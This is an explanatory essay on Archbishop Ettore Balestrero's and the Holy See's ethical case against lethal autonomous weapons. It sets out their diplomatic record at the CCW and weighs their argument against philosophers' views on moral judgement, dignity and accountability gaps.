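# Archbishop Ettore Balestrero's ethical case against machines making life-and-death decisions

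## Who is Balestrero, and what has he said about autonomous weapons?

Ettore Balestrero is a Catholic archbishop and the Holy See's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, conducts diplomacy and joins treaties as a state does. Balestrero has held the post since 2023, according to Catholic News Agency's *Vatican again calls for a moratorium on killer robots* (2024). He has used it to argue that states must never leave the killing of a human being to a machine. His argument concerns autonomous weapons, which diplomats in Geneva have debated for more than a decade without producing a treaty.

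His formal titles are apostolic nuncio, which means papal ambassador, and permanent observer. Vatican City State's *WSIS Forum and AI for Good Global Summit 2026 Conclude in Geneva* (2026) also lists him as observer to the World Trade Organization and representative to the International Organization for Migration. "Observer" describes the Holy See's standing at the United Nations, where it is not a member state. The debate on autonomous weapons takes place under a separate treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), to which the Holy See is a full party. Its delegates speak in the general debates, comment on drafts and submit their own working papers. The parties decide by consensus, so a small delegation formally has as much say as a large one, but in practice the Holy See can only persuade because it has no weapons programme to bargain with.

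States adopted the CCW in 1980 to restrict weapons that strike indiscriminately or injure excessively, such as land mines. Separate protocols cover particular weapons, but none yet covers autonomous weapons, according to PCH24.pl's *Stolica Apostolska podkreśla* (2026). The parties have assigned the issue to a Group of Governmental Experts, where delegates work on a possible text. The group's latest mandate was the first to run for three years and required a report to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference at the end of 2026, according to Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Balestrero's two speeches to this group in 2024 are the core of his record on weapons.

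### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, as National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots* (2024) mentions. The usual working definition is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

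In 2024 Crux, a Catholic news site, described an Israeli gun system on the Gaza border fence that could identify targets and suggest action. If soldiers set such a gun to fire by itself on anyone its sensors classed as an intruder, it would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, because no person would have chosen the individual it shot.

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because its crew watches the video feed and one of them fires the missile, even if they sit thousands of kilometres away. Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition. Crux gives the example of Habsora, an Israeli AI system that finds bombing targets in Gaza much faster than people could. People still carry out the attack. Ukraine's drones, as Crux described them in 2024, came closer to meeting the definition. They could fly and strike with considerable independence, but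 a person still had to lock on to the target, a step many observers expected to become unnecessary.

### The position he inherited

The Holy See's campaign predates Balestrero. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, who held the Geneva post a decade before him, raised the subject at the annual meeting of the CCW's parties in *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* (2013). According to Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014), he told them in May 2014 that the Holy See was "most troubled" by systems that might go beyond surveillance to "actually engaging human targets", and he recommended precaution over what he called illusions.

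Tomasi also said that autonomous weapons had "a huge deficit" that respect for humanitarian law alone could not repair (Vatican Radio, *Archb. Tomasi*, 2014), a claim that shaped much of what followed. Humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires fighters to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm. If Tomasi was right, even a machine that met those duties perfectly would be objectionable. He said the same of drones, so his objection extends beyond autonomy.

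Glatz reported in *Vatican official* that in 2018 Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič urged a ban on autonomous weapons before they became widespread, saying they could alter the nature of warfare "irreversibly" and leave it "more detached from human agency". He also wanted to prevent an arms race and the inequality and instability he expected from it.

The Holy See's statements became more technical in 2021. That August its Geneva mission warned the expert group about swarms of small "kamikaze" drones over cities. It argued that without direct supervision, such swarms might misidentify their targets because of a hidden bias learned from too small a data set (quoted in Catholic Review). By December the Holy See was openly disappointed with the expert group's "minimal progress" towards negotiations (Zengarini, 2021, *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*). That month it submitted a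 working paper, "Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems", to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference. Archbishop Fortunatus Nwachukwu then held the Geneva post until 2023, when Balestrero took over a case the Holy See had been making for about ten years.

### The two speeches of 2024

Balestrero addressed the expert group on 4 March 2024. He drew on Pope Francis's message for that year's World Day of Peace, in which the pope called research on autonomous weapons "a cause for grave ethical concern". Balestrero said that machines are "objects and not subjects", and so cannot truly think, feel, decide or answer for what they do. Merlo reports in *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* that he asked the group to give priority to discussing how to prohibit and regulate the weapons. Balestrero made this request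 as part of a much larger hope, the abolition of war, and said that the real solution was "conversion to a culture of peace".

On 26 August, in *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*, Balestrero (2024) asked for "a solid legally binding instrument" and, until states have one, an immediate moratorium (an agreed temporary halt) on the development and use of autonomous weapons. Because the moratorium would cover development, a government could not keep developing new systems even if it promised not to deploy them. He said the pace of technology made this urgent, and found it "profoundly distressing" that battlefields were becoming testing grounds for ever more sophisticated weapons.

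Much of the rest dealt with drafting. The chair of the group had circulated a "rolling text", a working draft revised as delegations comment. Balestrero supported the chair's plan to identify which systems are wholly or partly incompatible with humanitarian law and other obligations, so that states could prohibit or restrict them accordingly. He welcomed the draft's references to "appropriate control" and "human judgement" but wanted both terms clarified, though he did not define them himself. He wanted human dignity to stay at the centre of the talks, and he repeated Francis's distinction between a machine's choice and a human decision. He also cited a conference on autonomous weapons held in Vienna that April as a sign of a growing "conscience publique" that delegates could not ignore. The phrase recalls the Martens clause, a long-standing principle of humanitarian law under which the "dictates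 of public conscience" still protect people where no treaty gives a rule.

Balestrero's speech does not make clear whether he wanted the treaty to ban every autonomous weapon. He quoted Francis's appeal to leaders to "ultimately ban their use", but he also endorsed a combination of prohibitions and restrictions, and restrictions make sense only for weapons that remain legal. The moratorium would cover all autonomous weapons, but the permanent rules might be narrower.

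Balestrero was speaking for the Holy See, and his speech, about two pages long, keeps close to the institution's written positions. Three of the speech's five footnotes cite a single address by Francis, and one cites his 2015 encyclical on the environment, *Laudato Si'*. The other cites the Holy See's 2021 working paper in support of what sounds like Balestrero's most personal claim, that the human capacity for moral judgement "cannot be replicated by any set of algorithms".

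### Who said "No machine should ever choose"?

The sentence most often linked to Balestrero's name, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being," comes from Pope Francis, who said it to G7 leaders in Italy on 14 June 2024. The published text of Balestrero's August speech puts the sentence in quotation marks and cites the pope's address in a note. The copy of the speech in Catholic News World's *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban on Lethal A.I* has the same wording and note. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026) also credits Francis.

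Crux, however, quotes Balestrero as saying, in his own voice, "No machine should ever make the decision to take a human life." That sentence does not appear in the published text. Crux may have paraphrased, or translated back into English from another language. The change matters because in the same speech Balestrero reserves the word "decision" for human beings and allows machines only "choices". Crux also attributes to Balestrero a line about safeguarding human control over AI programs, on which "human dignity itself depends", but that line, too, is a quotation from Francis's G7 address.

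### Under Pope Leo XIV

The Holy See continued to call for a treaty after Francis died in April 2025. On 22 May, it told a meeting in New York that it strongly supported a binding instrument prohibiting these weapons by 2026 (Holy See, 2025). A separate mission represents the Holy See there, so Balestrero did not deliver this statement. Payne (2026), in *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial*, recalls that in December 2025 the new pope, Leo XIV, criticised political and military leaders for evading responsibility as they delegated decisions about life and death to machines.

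Leo then gave the position a firmer base in Church teaching with his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal papal letter on doctrine that deals with the human person in the age of AI. It is dated 15 May 2026, and the Vatican released it on 25 May. In the passage Human Rights Watch quotes, Leo wrote that no one may hand a decision about lethal force over to "opaque or automated processes", and that it must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". His reason was that moral judgement requires conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of another human being as a person, and that calculation supplies none of these.

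Balestrero echoed the encyclical on 7 July 2026 at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where he spoke about AI in general. He called for "robust governance" and said that "every critical choice made by an automated system must be subject to human oversight" (Catholic Culture, *Vatican diplomat calls for 'robust governance' of AI*). That rule would plainly cover targeting systems. He also wanted automated decision-making to be transparent, so that people could trace responsibility from a system's developers to those who deploy it, and he warned against concentrating the technology in a few powerful corporations. His reason was that "full moral causality belongs only to personal agents" (de Carvalho 2026, *Holy See*), which is close to his 2024 remark about objects and subjects but more philosophical in its language.

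The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Silverman (2026) reported in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* that Leo had encouraged the states attending in a post on X on 30 October, and had repeated the encyclical's demand that AI be "disarmed". The Holy See submitted a working paper to the conference, numbered CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10 and dated 19 November. Press accounts attribute the paper to the Holy See and do not name Balestrero as its presenter, so its words should not be attributed to him.

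The paper repeats the complaint from Balestrero's August 2024 speech that battlefields have become testing grounds. Its requirement of "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" and its statement that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to a calculation" come directly from the encyclical; Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026) quotes both. Less than two weeks later, Archbishop Christophe El-Kassis, who represents the Holy See in New York, applied the same requirement of human control to AI in nuclear command systems, according to Catholic World Report's *Holy See warns UN nuclear ban conference of rising ‘culture of power’* (2026).

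The paper makes more specific demands than Balestrero did in August 2024. The Holy See again called for a binding agreement and a moratorium on developing and using autonomous weapons, and said it most wanted to outlaw systems that "target human beings" and those "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". These quotations come from Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, which includes the prohibition in the moratorium. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) instead includes it in the future treaty, which would regulate all other autonomous weapons. The Holy See also revived a 2021 proposal for an international organisation to oversee AI.

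On InfoVaticana's reading, some autonomous weapons would remain lawful. A system that shoots down incoming missiles over open sea might be allowed. One that hunts tanks would be harder to justify, since tanks have crews and often move near civilians. Taken literally, the phrase about accidental casualties could extend the ban to many weapons that never target people.

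## Why does Balestrero say a machine cannot decide to kill?

Balestrero holds that killing a person calls for moral judgement and that a machine has none, however good its aim. He has never set this out step by step, and he leaves his listeners to supply some of the links. A full version needs six steps:

1. *A decision to kill a person requires moral judgement.* Balestrero assumes this and does not argue for it.
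2. *Only a moral agent can exercise moral judgement.* A moral agent is a being that can weigh moral reasons, act on them and take praise or blame for the result. Balestrero comes close to this when he credits the human person with "a unique capacity for moral judgement and ethical decision-making". The general claim about moral agents is an addition.
3. *Machines are not moral agents.* This one is his: machines are "objects and not subjects" and cannot truly decide, in Merlo's report of his March 2024 speech. In August he added that autonomous weapons "cannot be considered as morally responsible entities".
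4. *So a machine cannot make a decision to kill.* This follows from the first three.
5. *No one may bring about a killing unless a person has made that decision.* Balestrero does not state this, but he needs it.
6. *So no one may leave the decision to a machine.* This is his conclusion, which he gives in Pope Francis's words: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

The fifth premise, which is easy to miss, is that deliberate killing is an act that someone must decide on. The fact that a machine cannot decide is an objection only if this premise is true. An airbag cannot decide anything either, and airbags have occasionally killed people, yet nobody wants to ban them for lacking moral judgement. Most people probably accept the premise, but it is a moral claim about people and does not follow from any fact about machines.

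Balestrero is most explicit about the third premise, and the Holy See has kept to it. *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Pope Leo XIV's version, "machines are tools, not persons". Some philosophers would dispute it. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued that a system can be a moral agent without having a mind if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state by itself, can adapt its own rules and can do good or harm. But they don't call such a system responsible. They suggest that people can modify or delete a system that misbehaves, but that blaming it makes no sense. Their view is closer to Balestrero's than it first appears, since he denies that weapons are *responsible* and says little about other kinds of agency.

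### Choice and decision

To explain what machines lack, Balestrero borrows a distinction from Francis's 2024 address to the G7. Balestrero says machines "merely produce technical algorithmic choices". A navigation program does this when it compares several routes and returns the quickest. Francis said the criterion for such a choice may be a fixed rule or a statistical inference from data, so the description covers modern AI systems as well as older software.

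A person can do that too, but can also decide. In the passage Balestrero quotes, a decision "demands a practical evaluation", and an ethical decision takes account of an action's outcomes, the values at stake and the duties those values create. Francis connected this ability with *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for practical wisdom, the skill of judging what to do in a particular situation when no rule settles it.

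Francis uses the word "choice" for machines and keeps "decision" for people, which is a little unusual for a pope. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian on whom much Catholic moral thought relies, held that even animals do not choose, because choice involves reason. The labels themselves matter little, but if machines really do choose, it is unclear what "no machine should ever choose" forbids.

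The sentence makes the best sense as a rule for people: commanders, governments and engineers must not set things up so that an algorithm's selection settles who dies and no person decides on that death. A program that ranks possible targets could comply if someone then really did decide, but a weapon that ranks them and fires would not. The sentence cannot be an instruction to machines, because on Balestrero's own account they are objects and cannot take instruction in ethics. Nor can it mean that machines are unable to choose. Replacing "choose" with "decide" would not help, since the sentence would then forbid machines to do something he says they cannot do anyway.

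A defender of autonomous weapons can accept all of this and still say that a person decided. The US Department of Defense took roughly this line in a briefing paper of March 2026, which ICN's *The Neanderthal and the Terminator* quotes. Human judgement over the use of force, the department wrote, "does not require manual human control of the weapon system", but it does require broader human involvement in how, when, where and why forces use the weapon. If an officer sends an autonomous weapon into a valley for six hours with orders to attack armed men, then on the American view the officer has exercised judgement over every death that follows. Balestrero would presumably reply that the officer decided to use the weapon but did not decide to kill any particular man in the valley. To defend that reply, he would need to explain how specific a decision to kill has to be, which he has not done.

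### A fighter raises his hands

Suppose one of the armed men in the valley drops his rifle and raises his hands. Humanitarian law forbids soldiers to attack a fighter who clearly shows that he intends to surrender, unless he keeps fighting or tries to escape.

The weapon carries a classifier, a program that sorts what its sensors detect into categories and attaches a score to each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gave the man a score of 0.94 for "enemy combatant" while he held the rifle, and that its makers set the weapon to fire above 0.90. When the rifle falls, the score might drop to 0.60, and the weapon would hold its fire. Or the score might drop only to 0.93, because the man still wears a uniform, stands among other fighters and holds his arms as if throwing a grenade. Then the weapon would kill him. In both cases the program compares a number with a threshold that somebody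 chose months earlier, perhaps in another country.

A soldier facing the same man may also get it wrong, because he is frightened or suspects a trick. But he can understand that the man is a person asking to live, and that the gesture has changed what he owes the man. In Francis's terms, he can consider the outcome (a prisoner or an ambush), the value at stake (the man's life) and the resulting duty to accept the surrender, even at some risk to himself. He can also shout an order and wait for the man to respond.

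In a paper for the expert group, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people put wounded, sick and surrendering fighters at risk, and might break the ban on "no quarter", the refusal to let an enemy survive by surrendering. A borderline case may already have occurred in Libya in 2020. Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit and humanitarian worker writing on an ICRC blog, recalls a report that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, attacked retreating fighters there although no human had authorised the specific strike. The law generally allows attacks on fighters who are retreating but not surrendering, though retreat and surrender can look much alike from above.

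Balestrero's objection would apply even if the classifier never made a mistake. Engineers could train it on thousands of surrenders, or add a rule that the weapon must hold fire whenever surrender is at least 5 per cent likely. The weapon might then never fire on the surrendering man. On Balestrero's view it would still not have judged that he *ought* to live, because nothing in the weapon can recognise a duty. An engineer could fairly answer that the 5 per cent rule contains the duty, because a person wrote it to protect people who try to surrender. That is a good answer for the cases the engineer foresaw, but a weaker one for a man who raises one arm because the other is broken, or whose comrade keeps shooting from behind him. In such cases the rule may give the wrong result, and nobody is present to notice.

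### Conscience and the human virtues

The Holy See says machines lack conscience. The Catechism, the official summary of Catholic teaching, defines conscience as a judgement of reason by which a person recognises the moral quality of a concrete act before, during or after doing it. In WP.10, its working paper of November 2026, the Holy See adopted Pope Leo's contrast between conscience and calculation.

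Owuamanam gives a fuller version of the argument. A human may authorise the system, he writes, but at the moment of death no one "holds that death in conscience and chooses it". The person who authorised it never has to face the killing. He thinks killing without the moral experience of "sober, unflinching awareness" of what it means to end a life is wrong, however low the system's error rate.

Taken strictly, his demand would rule out much more than autonomous weapons. The crew of a long-range missile do not hold each death in conscience at the moment it happens, and may never learn who died. The Catechism's definition is less strict because it allows conscience to judge an act in advance, but the act must be concrete. A missile crew at least knows which building it is about to hit, while the officer who sent the weapon into the valley knows only what type of person it may attack.

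Monsignor Pacho, speaking for the Holy See in February 2026, went further. According to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026), he said that the human capacity for moral judgement "disappears" when autonomous weapons "become" the combatants. This seems overstated. Designers, lawyers and commanders all make judgements before such a weapon takes off, but no human makes a judgement about the particular person it attacks.

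The Holy See also connects conscience to the law. In WP.10 it said that proportionality and distinction require "unique and irreplaceable human virtues" (translated from InfoVaticana's Spanish). In law, distinction means telling fighters from civilians, and proportionality means keeping civilian harm from being excessive compared with the military advantage. The Holy See's Geneva mission had already said in 2021 that humanitarian law relies on "interpretation, good faith and prudential judgment", and that "the human person is irreplaceable" in reading a changing situation, as Catholic Review reported. In Catholic tradition, a virtue is a settled disposition to see what is right and do it, and prudence is the virtue of judging particular cases well.

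The claim is more convincing for proportionality than for distinction. Telling a tank from a bus is a matter of recognition, and a machine doesn't obviously need virtue to do it. Telling a farmer with a rifle from a fighter is harder, but still partly a question of fact. Proportionality requires weighing things that have no common unit, such as dead civilians and a captured bridge. Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded. A programmer could assign numbers to both sides, but the numbers would be the programmer's own moral judgement, made without knowledge of the attack.

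The claim is ambiguous, however. The Holy See might mean that only a virtuous being can reliably reach the right answer, which is a prediction that test results could prove false. Or it might mean that even a right answer is worth less if it does not come from virtue. The law does not support this second claim, since a soldier who spares civilians only because he fears a court martial has fully complied with the law.

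### Would a better machine answer the objection?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually obey humanitarian law better than human soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is identified, where a frightened soldier would shoot. It does not get angry or seek revenge, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Arkin also worried that people under stress can see only what they expect to see, which he thought contributed to a US warship shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

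Balestrero cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, published in 2006, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect.

Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a software component that checks each planned attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and blocks any that would break them. He did not claim that such a system was ready for use. Like Balestrero, he later supported a moratorium, but only until robots could outperform soldiers. Balestrero's reasons include no level of performance at which a machine would qualify.

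If Arkin is right about performance, the prediction that only human virtue can apply the law correctly is doubtful. The premise that machines are objects (3) still holds, because even a flawless machine would be an object and not a moral agent. But better performance makes it harder to defend the premises that killing requires moral judgement (1) and that no killing may go ahead without a human decision (5). If a platoon clearing a town would wrongly kill ten civilians and a machine would wrongly kill two, someone who still insists on sending the platoon has to tell the families of eight people why a human decision was worth their lives. Balestrero did not address this case in either of his 2024 speeches.

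Balestrero could give a partial answer, because his conclusion restricts only choices to *take* life, and Arkin's governor can only block an attack. His argument would allow an army to fit the same software to a soldier's weapon, where it could refuse an unlawful shot while the soldier still decided on every lawful one. This would also fit the Holy See's view, in WP.10, that technical support must stay subordinate to human judgement (PCH24.pl). It would lack some of the advantages Arkin claims, since the soldier would still be in danger and slower than a machine. On the loss of speed, the Holy See replies that neither speed nor effectiveness can be the overriding standard when a decision is irreversible. That is a fair reply to an army that wants to win faster, but it is harder to make to the eight families.

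Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered a more philosophical defence in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They argue that programmers cannot reproduce moral judgement because no list of rules can capture it. They also argue that even if Arkin were right, and a machine made the same choices as a perfectly moral soldier or better ones, it would not make them for the right reasons, because it has no reasons at all.

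To show why this matters, Purves and his colleagues describe a man who hates an ethnic group and longs to murder its members. His country fights a just war against invaders who belong to that group. He enlists, keeps every rule of war and kills many enemy soldiers, each time out of hatred. Most people would still find something badly wrong with what he does. A machine has no hatred, so a closer comparison is a soldier who kills with complete indifference. Purves and his colleagues think this is wrong too, but they count it as one moral defect among other considerations. Saving enough lives could outweigh it, so their position is milder than Balestrero's "ever".

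It is also hard to reconcile with his premise that machines are objects. If an autonomous weapon is just an object, like a bullet, then the reasons that count must be those of the people who built and launched it, and their reasons might be excellent. Michael Robillard made much the same point in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), arguing that what looks like a machine's decision is really a set of earlier human decisions. Balestrero can avoid the problem by dropping any complaint about the machine's reasons and instead blaming people for launching it without judging whom it would kill. Robillard's point doesn't refute that criticism, but the criticism depends entirely on the unstated fifth premise.

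### Dignity, the victim's and the killer's

Human dignity is the equal worth that every person has by being human. In Catholic teaching, God gives it and nobody can lose it, so using a weapon on someone can fail to respect their dignity but cannot destroy it. The Holy See's argument concerns both the person who dies and the person who should have made the decision.

The Holy See discusses the victim mainly in WP.10. By Payne's account, it said there that AI has made war "faster and more impersonal", partly by reducing victims to data. The man in the valley dies because he fits a profile. His name, his reasons for fighting and his wish to stop affect the result only if they alter the score. Owuamanam describes this as treating a person as something "to be processed rather than someone to be reckoned with".

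Balestrero himself focuses on what a person loses by handing the decision over. His August speech contains one direct argument from dignity, Francis's line from his G7 address that it "itself depends" on human control over AI. In the same address, Francis warned that taking away people's power to decide about their own lives would condemn humanity to a future without hope. The Vatican's declaration *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), which Balestrero does not cite, helps explain this argument. It distinguishes the dignity that nobody can lose from "moral dignity", which people can betray by how they use their freedom. On this reading, a commander who lets a machine decide who dies has failed to act as a moral being when it was his duty to do so.

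Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher, doubts that any of this is unique to autonomous weapons. In *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016), he argues that weapons can violate dignity, for instance by keeping a population in constant terror, but that it makes no difference to the victims whether a robot or a crewed bomber does it. Artillery shells and bombs also kill without regard for the person they hit.

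Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist, came to a similar view in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019), although she is sympathetic to restricting the weapons. She found that they offend against dignity in several senses, but concluded that none of these is unique to them. Because "dignity" also has too many meanings to support the case alone, she advised campaigners to use other arguments alongside it.

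One possible reply is that a person chooses a shell's target, whereas an autonomous weapon sorts and kills people in a single process, treating the victim as a set of measurements. But people do this to one another as well. American drone crews have carried out "signature strikes" on unidentified men because their behaviour matched a pattern. Owuamanam concedes this when he writes that the same assumptions let a database reduce a refugee to a datum. The Holy See can accept the point, since it has long objected to armed drones too, and the same objection may be true of many weapons. But it means that the argument from the victim's side gives little reason to ban autonomous weapons in particular.

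The side Balestrero prefers holds up better against Birnbacher and Sharkey. A gunner who shells a house still decides to attack it, however little he thinks about the people inside, whereas an officer who releases an autonomous weapon gives up the decision about whom to attack. A soldier who buries a land mine and walks away also gives up that decision, and the mine is probably the closest older parallel to what Balestrero objects to.

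## Who answers for the killing, and what must human control involve?

Balestrero told the expert group in March 2024 that machines cannot "be held accountable for their actions", as Merlo reported, but he did not elaborate. A rifle cannot be held accountable either, but nobody worries about that because a person aims and fires it. His remark becomes an objection to autonomous weapons only if the machine's part in a killing makes it unfair to blame the people behind it. Philosophers call this an accountability gap, or responsibility gap, a situation in which someone has been wrongly killed and no person can fairly be held accountable for it.

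The best-known argument that autonomous weapons would open such a gap is in the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the premise that an army fights justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths it causes. An army that kills without anyone being answerable treats its enemies "like vermin", he writes, and the families of the dead deserve to know who was responsible and why. Courts also need someone to be responsible, because they cannot try a war crime without a defendant. Sparrow allows for accidents but objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible, and he thinks anti-personnel mines already do.

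Sparrow then imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, and asks who should be put on trial. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. If it also learns from experience, they could not have predicted or controlled what it did, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander sent the aircraft out, but the orders only influenced its choice of target. Punishing the machine would make no sense either, he argues, because punishment requires something that can suffer, and no foreseeable weapon can.

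Sparrow's closest comparison for autonomous weapons is child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to take the blame. An army could always hold the commanding officer responsible, but it would then risk punishing officers for things they could not control. He concludes that using the weapons is unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officers who must answer for them.

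Balestrero can't adopt this argument as it stands, because it depends on the machine making its own choices. Sparrow compares a merely unpredictable weapon to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the fire stays responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place. Balestrero thinks machines are objects that never decide anything, so on his view a machine that sometimes hits the wrong target seems much like artillery. Any gap in responsibility would then have to come from limits on what the people involved could know and prevent.

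### An ambulance on the convoy's road

Suppose a commander sees drone footage of an enemy supply convoy and approves an attack on it with an autonomous munition. The munition will search ten kilometres of road for 20 minutes and dive on any military truck it finds. Soon after launch, jamming cuts the radio link. The convoy leaves the road, and an ambulance built on the same type of truck drives onto it with mud covering its red cross. The munition destroys the ambulance and kills three people. In tests, the software had picked the wrong kind of vehicle about once in 200 attacks (the figures in this example are invented).

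| | What they knew | What they intended | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | The software can confuse vehicles of similar shape | To recognise military trucks | Train it on more pictures of ambulances |
| Manufacturer's managers | The test results, which they gave the buyer | To deliver what the contract asked for | Delay the sale, or add a second sensor |
| Operator | The search area and time he entered | To hit the convoy | Enter a smaller area; after the jamming, nothing |
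| Commander | The error rate, and that civilians use the road | To hit the convoy | Wait, or send a crewed aircraft |
| State officials | The test results and the army's plans for the weapon | To equip the army | Refuse the weapon, or forbid its use on shared roads |

Nobody in the table wanted to hit an ambulance, and everyone could have done something that might have saved it.

Moral blame depends on whether someone took a risk without good enough reason. The commander is to blame if she knew of a field hospital up the road and launched anyway. The programmers are also to blame if they left out the ambulance pictures to meet a deadline. If everyone was careful and this was simply the one attack in 200, perhaps nobody deserves blame, although the commander still owes the families an explanation.

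Criminal guilt is harder to establish. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that it usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, while some other forms of legal liability require little more than having caused the harm. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, covers *intentional* attacks on medical vehicles, and nobody intended this one. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, courts can convict commanders who knew or should have known of their troops' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But a munition does not commit crimes, so the doctrine does not apply. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, instead uses it as a model for defining how much control people should keep over such weapons.

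Human crews can leave the same accountability gap. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military found that the crew had mistaken the hospital for a building held by the Taliban. It disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, and said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

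State liability fits the ambulance case better. A state must answer for its armed forces' breaches of humanitarian law, and the injured side need not find a guilty individual. The state could still argue that its forces took every feasible precaution and so broke no law. A treaty could remove that defence by making states pay for every such death regardless of fault. The families would then get compensation, but they might still not get what Sparrow thinks they deserve, a person who had reasons for the killing.

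### Answering for a risk

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that commanders have more control than Sparrow allows. He says a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would occur in none of them without that order. By this test, the commander did not control whether the munition hit this particular ambulance, since with slightly different traffic it would have hit a truck, or nothing. But she did control whether anyone on that road was put at risk, because no munition would have been in the air without her order. Himmelreich thinks control over the risk is enough to make her answerable.

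He compares such a commander to the head of a mountain rescue team who sends rangers out for an injured climber, knowing the danger. The climber and one of the rangers die. The head of the team may have decided well and deserve no blame, but must still explain the decision and perhaps apologise. Being unable to foresee the particular accident is no excuse, because everyone knows that rescues sometimes go wrong, as weapons do.

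This seems right for the ambulance, where the commander had a figure to weigh. It is less clear what she answers for if the army tested the software in a desert and assured her that it would work equally well in a snowbound town. She would have taken a much bigger risk than she knew. The people who assured her would then have the most to answer for, though they might be hard to find by then.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare responsibility for autonomous weapons to responsibility for a bridge. The engineer must build the bridge to a required degree of reliability, the "tolerance level", an inspector must check it, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If the bridge collapses, the driver is to blame if he took a seven-ton truck over a bridge rated for five, and the engineer is to blame if he put too much sand in the concrete. No one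 is to blame if the cause was a flood so rare that nobody had a duty to build for it. For autonomous weapons, public authorities would set the permitted rate of wrongful attacks, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders could use the weapon only in approved conditions. If regulators had approved a weapon for empty desert, a commander who sent it to a busy road would be to blame.

They set two conditions for the tolerance level. The weapon must put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as the technology allows. Suppose human crews attack the wrong vehicle once in 100 strikes. The munition, at one in 200, seems to meet the first condition. But if a second sensor would have cut the rate to one in 1,000, the munition fails the second condition, and whoever approved it without that sensor bears some responsibility for that choice.

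The first condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the risk to civilians also depends on how often an army attacks. If an army launches 1,000 cheap munitions instead of the 300 crewed strikes it would have flown, it should expect five wrongful attacks rather than three, leaving civilians worse off even though the weapon is more accurate.

Simpson and Müller accept that nobody will be to blame for the wrongful deaths that the tolerance level permits. They think this is acceptable if the weapon lowers civilians' overall risk, much as villagers can accept the small risk that a dam will burst if it protects them from worse floods. They favor regulating such weapons over banning them.

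After these replies, the remaining gap mostly concerns punishment. A soldier who deliberately shoots a prisoner can be tried for murder, but if an autonomous weapon kills the same prisoner through a classification error, there may be no criminal to try, even though the commander can answer for the risk and the state can pay compensation. That matters to a family who wants a conviction, but it is a weaker reason for banning the weapons than Sparrow first made it seem. His later paper *Robots and respect* (Sparrow 2016) argues that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics had acknowledged.

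In practice, everyone in the ambulance case can also say someone else was responsible. In a passage of his encyclical quoted by Human Rights Watch, Pope Leo proposes to settle this beforehand. He asks that responsibility "be clearly defined at every stage", from the people who design these systems to those who "rely on them for concrete decisions". This would help, but naming someone responsible in advance is unfair unless that person can affect what happens.

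### What counts as human control?

Balestrero had good reason to ask for clarity when he welcomed "appropriate control" and "human judgement" in the 2024 draft. An official who approves a type of weapon in peacetime has exercised some judgement, and so has an officer who watches a target for an hour before firing. Governments could sign a treaty containing either phrase and understand quite differently what they had promised.

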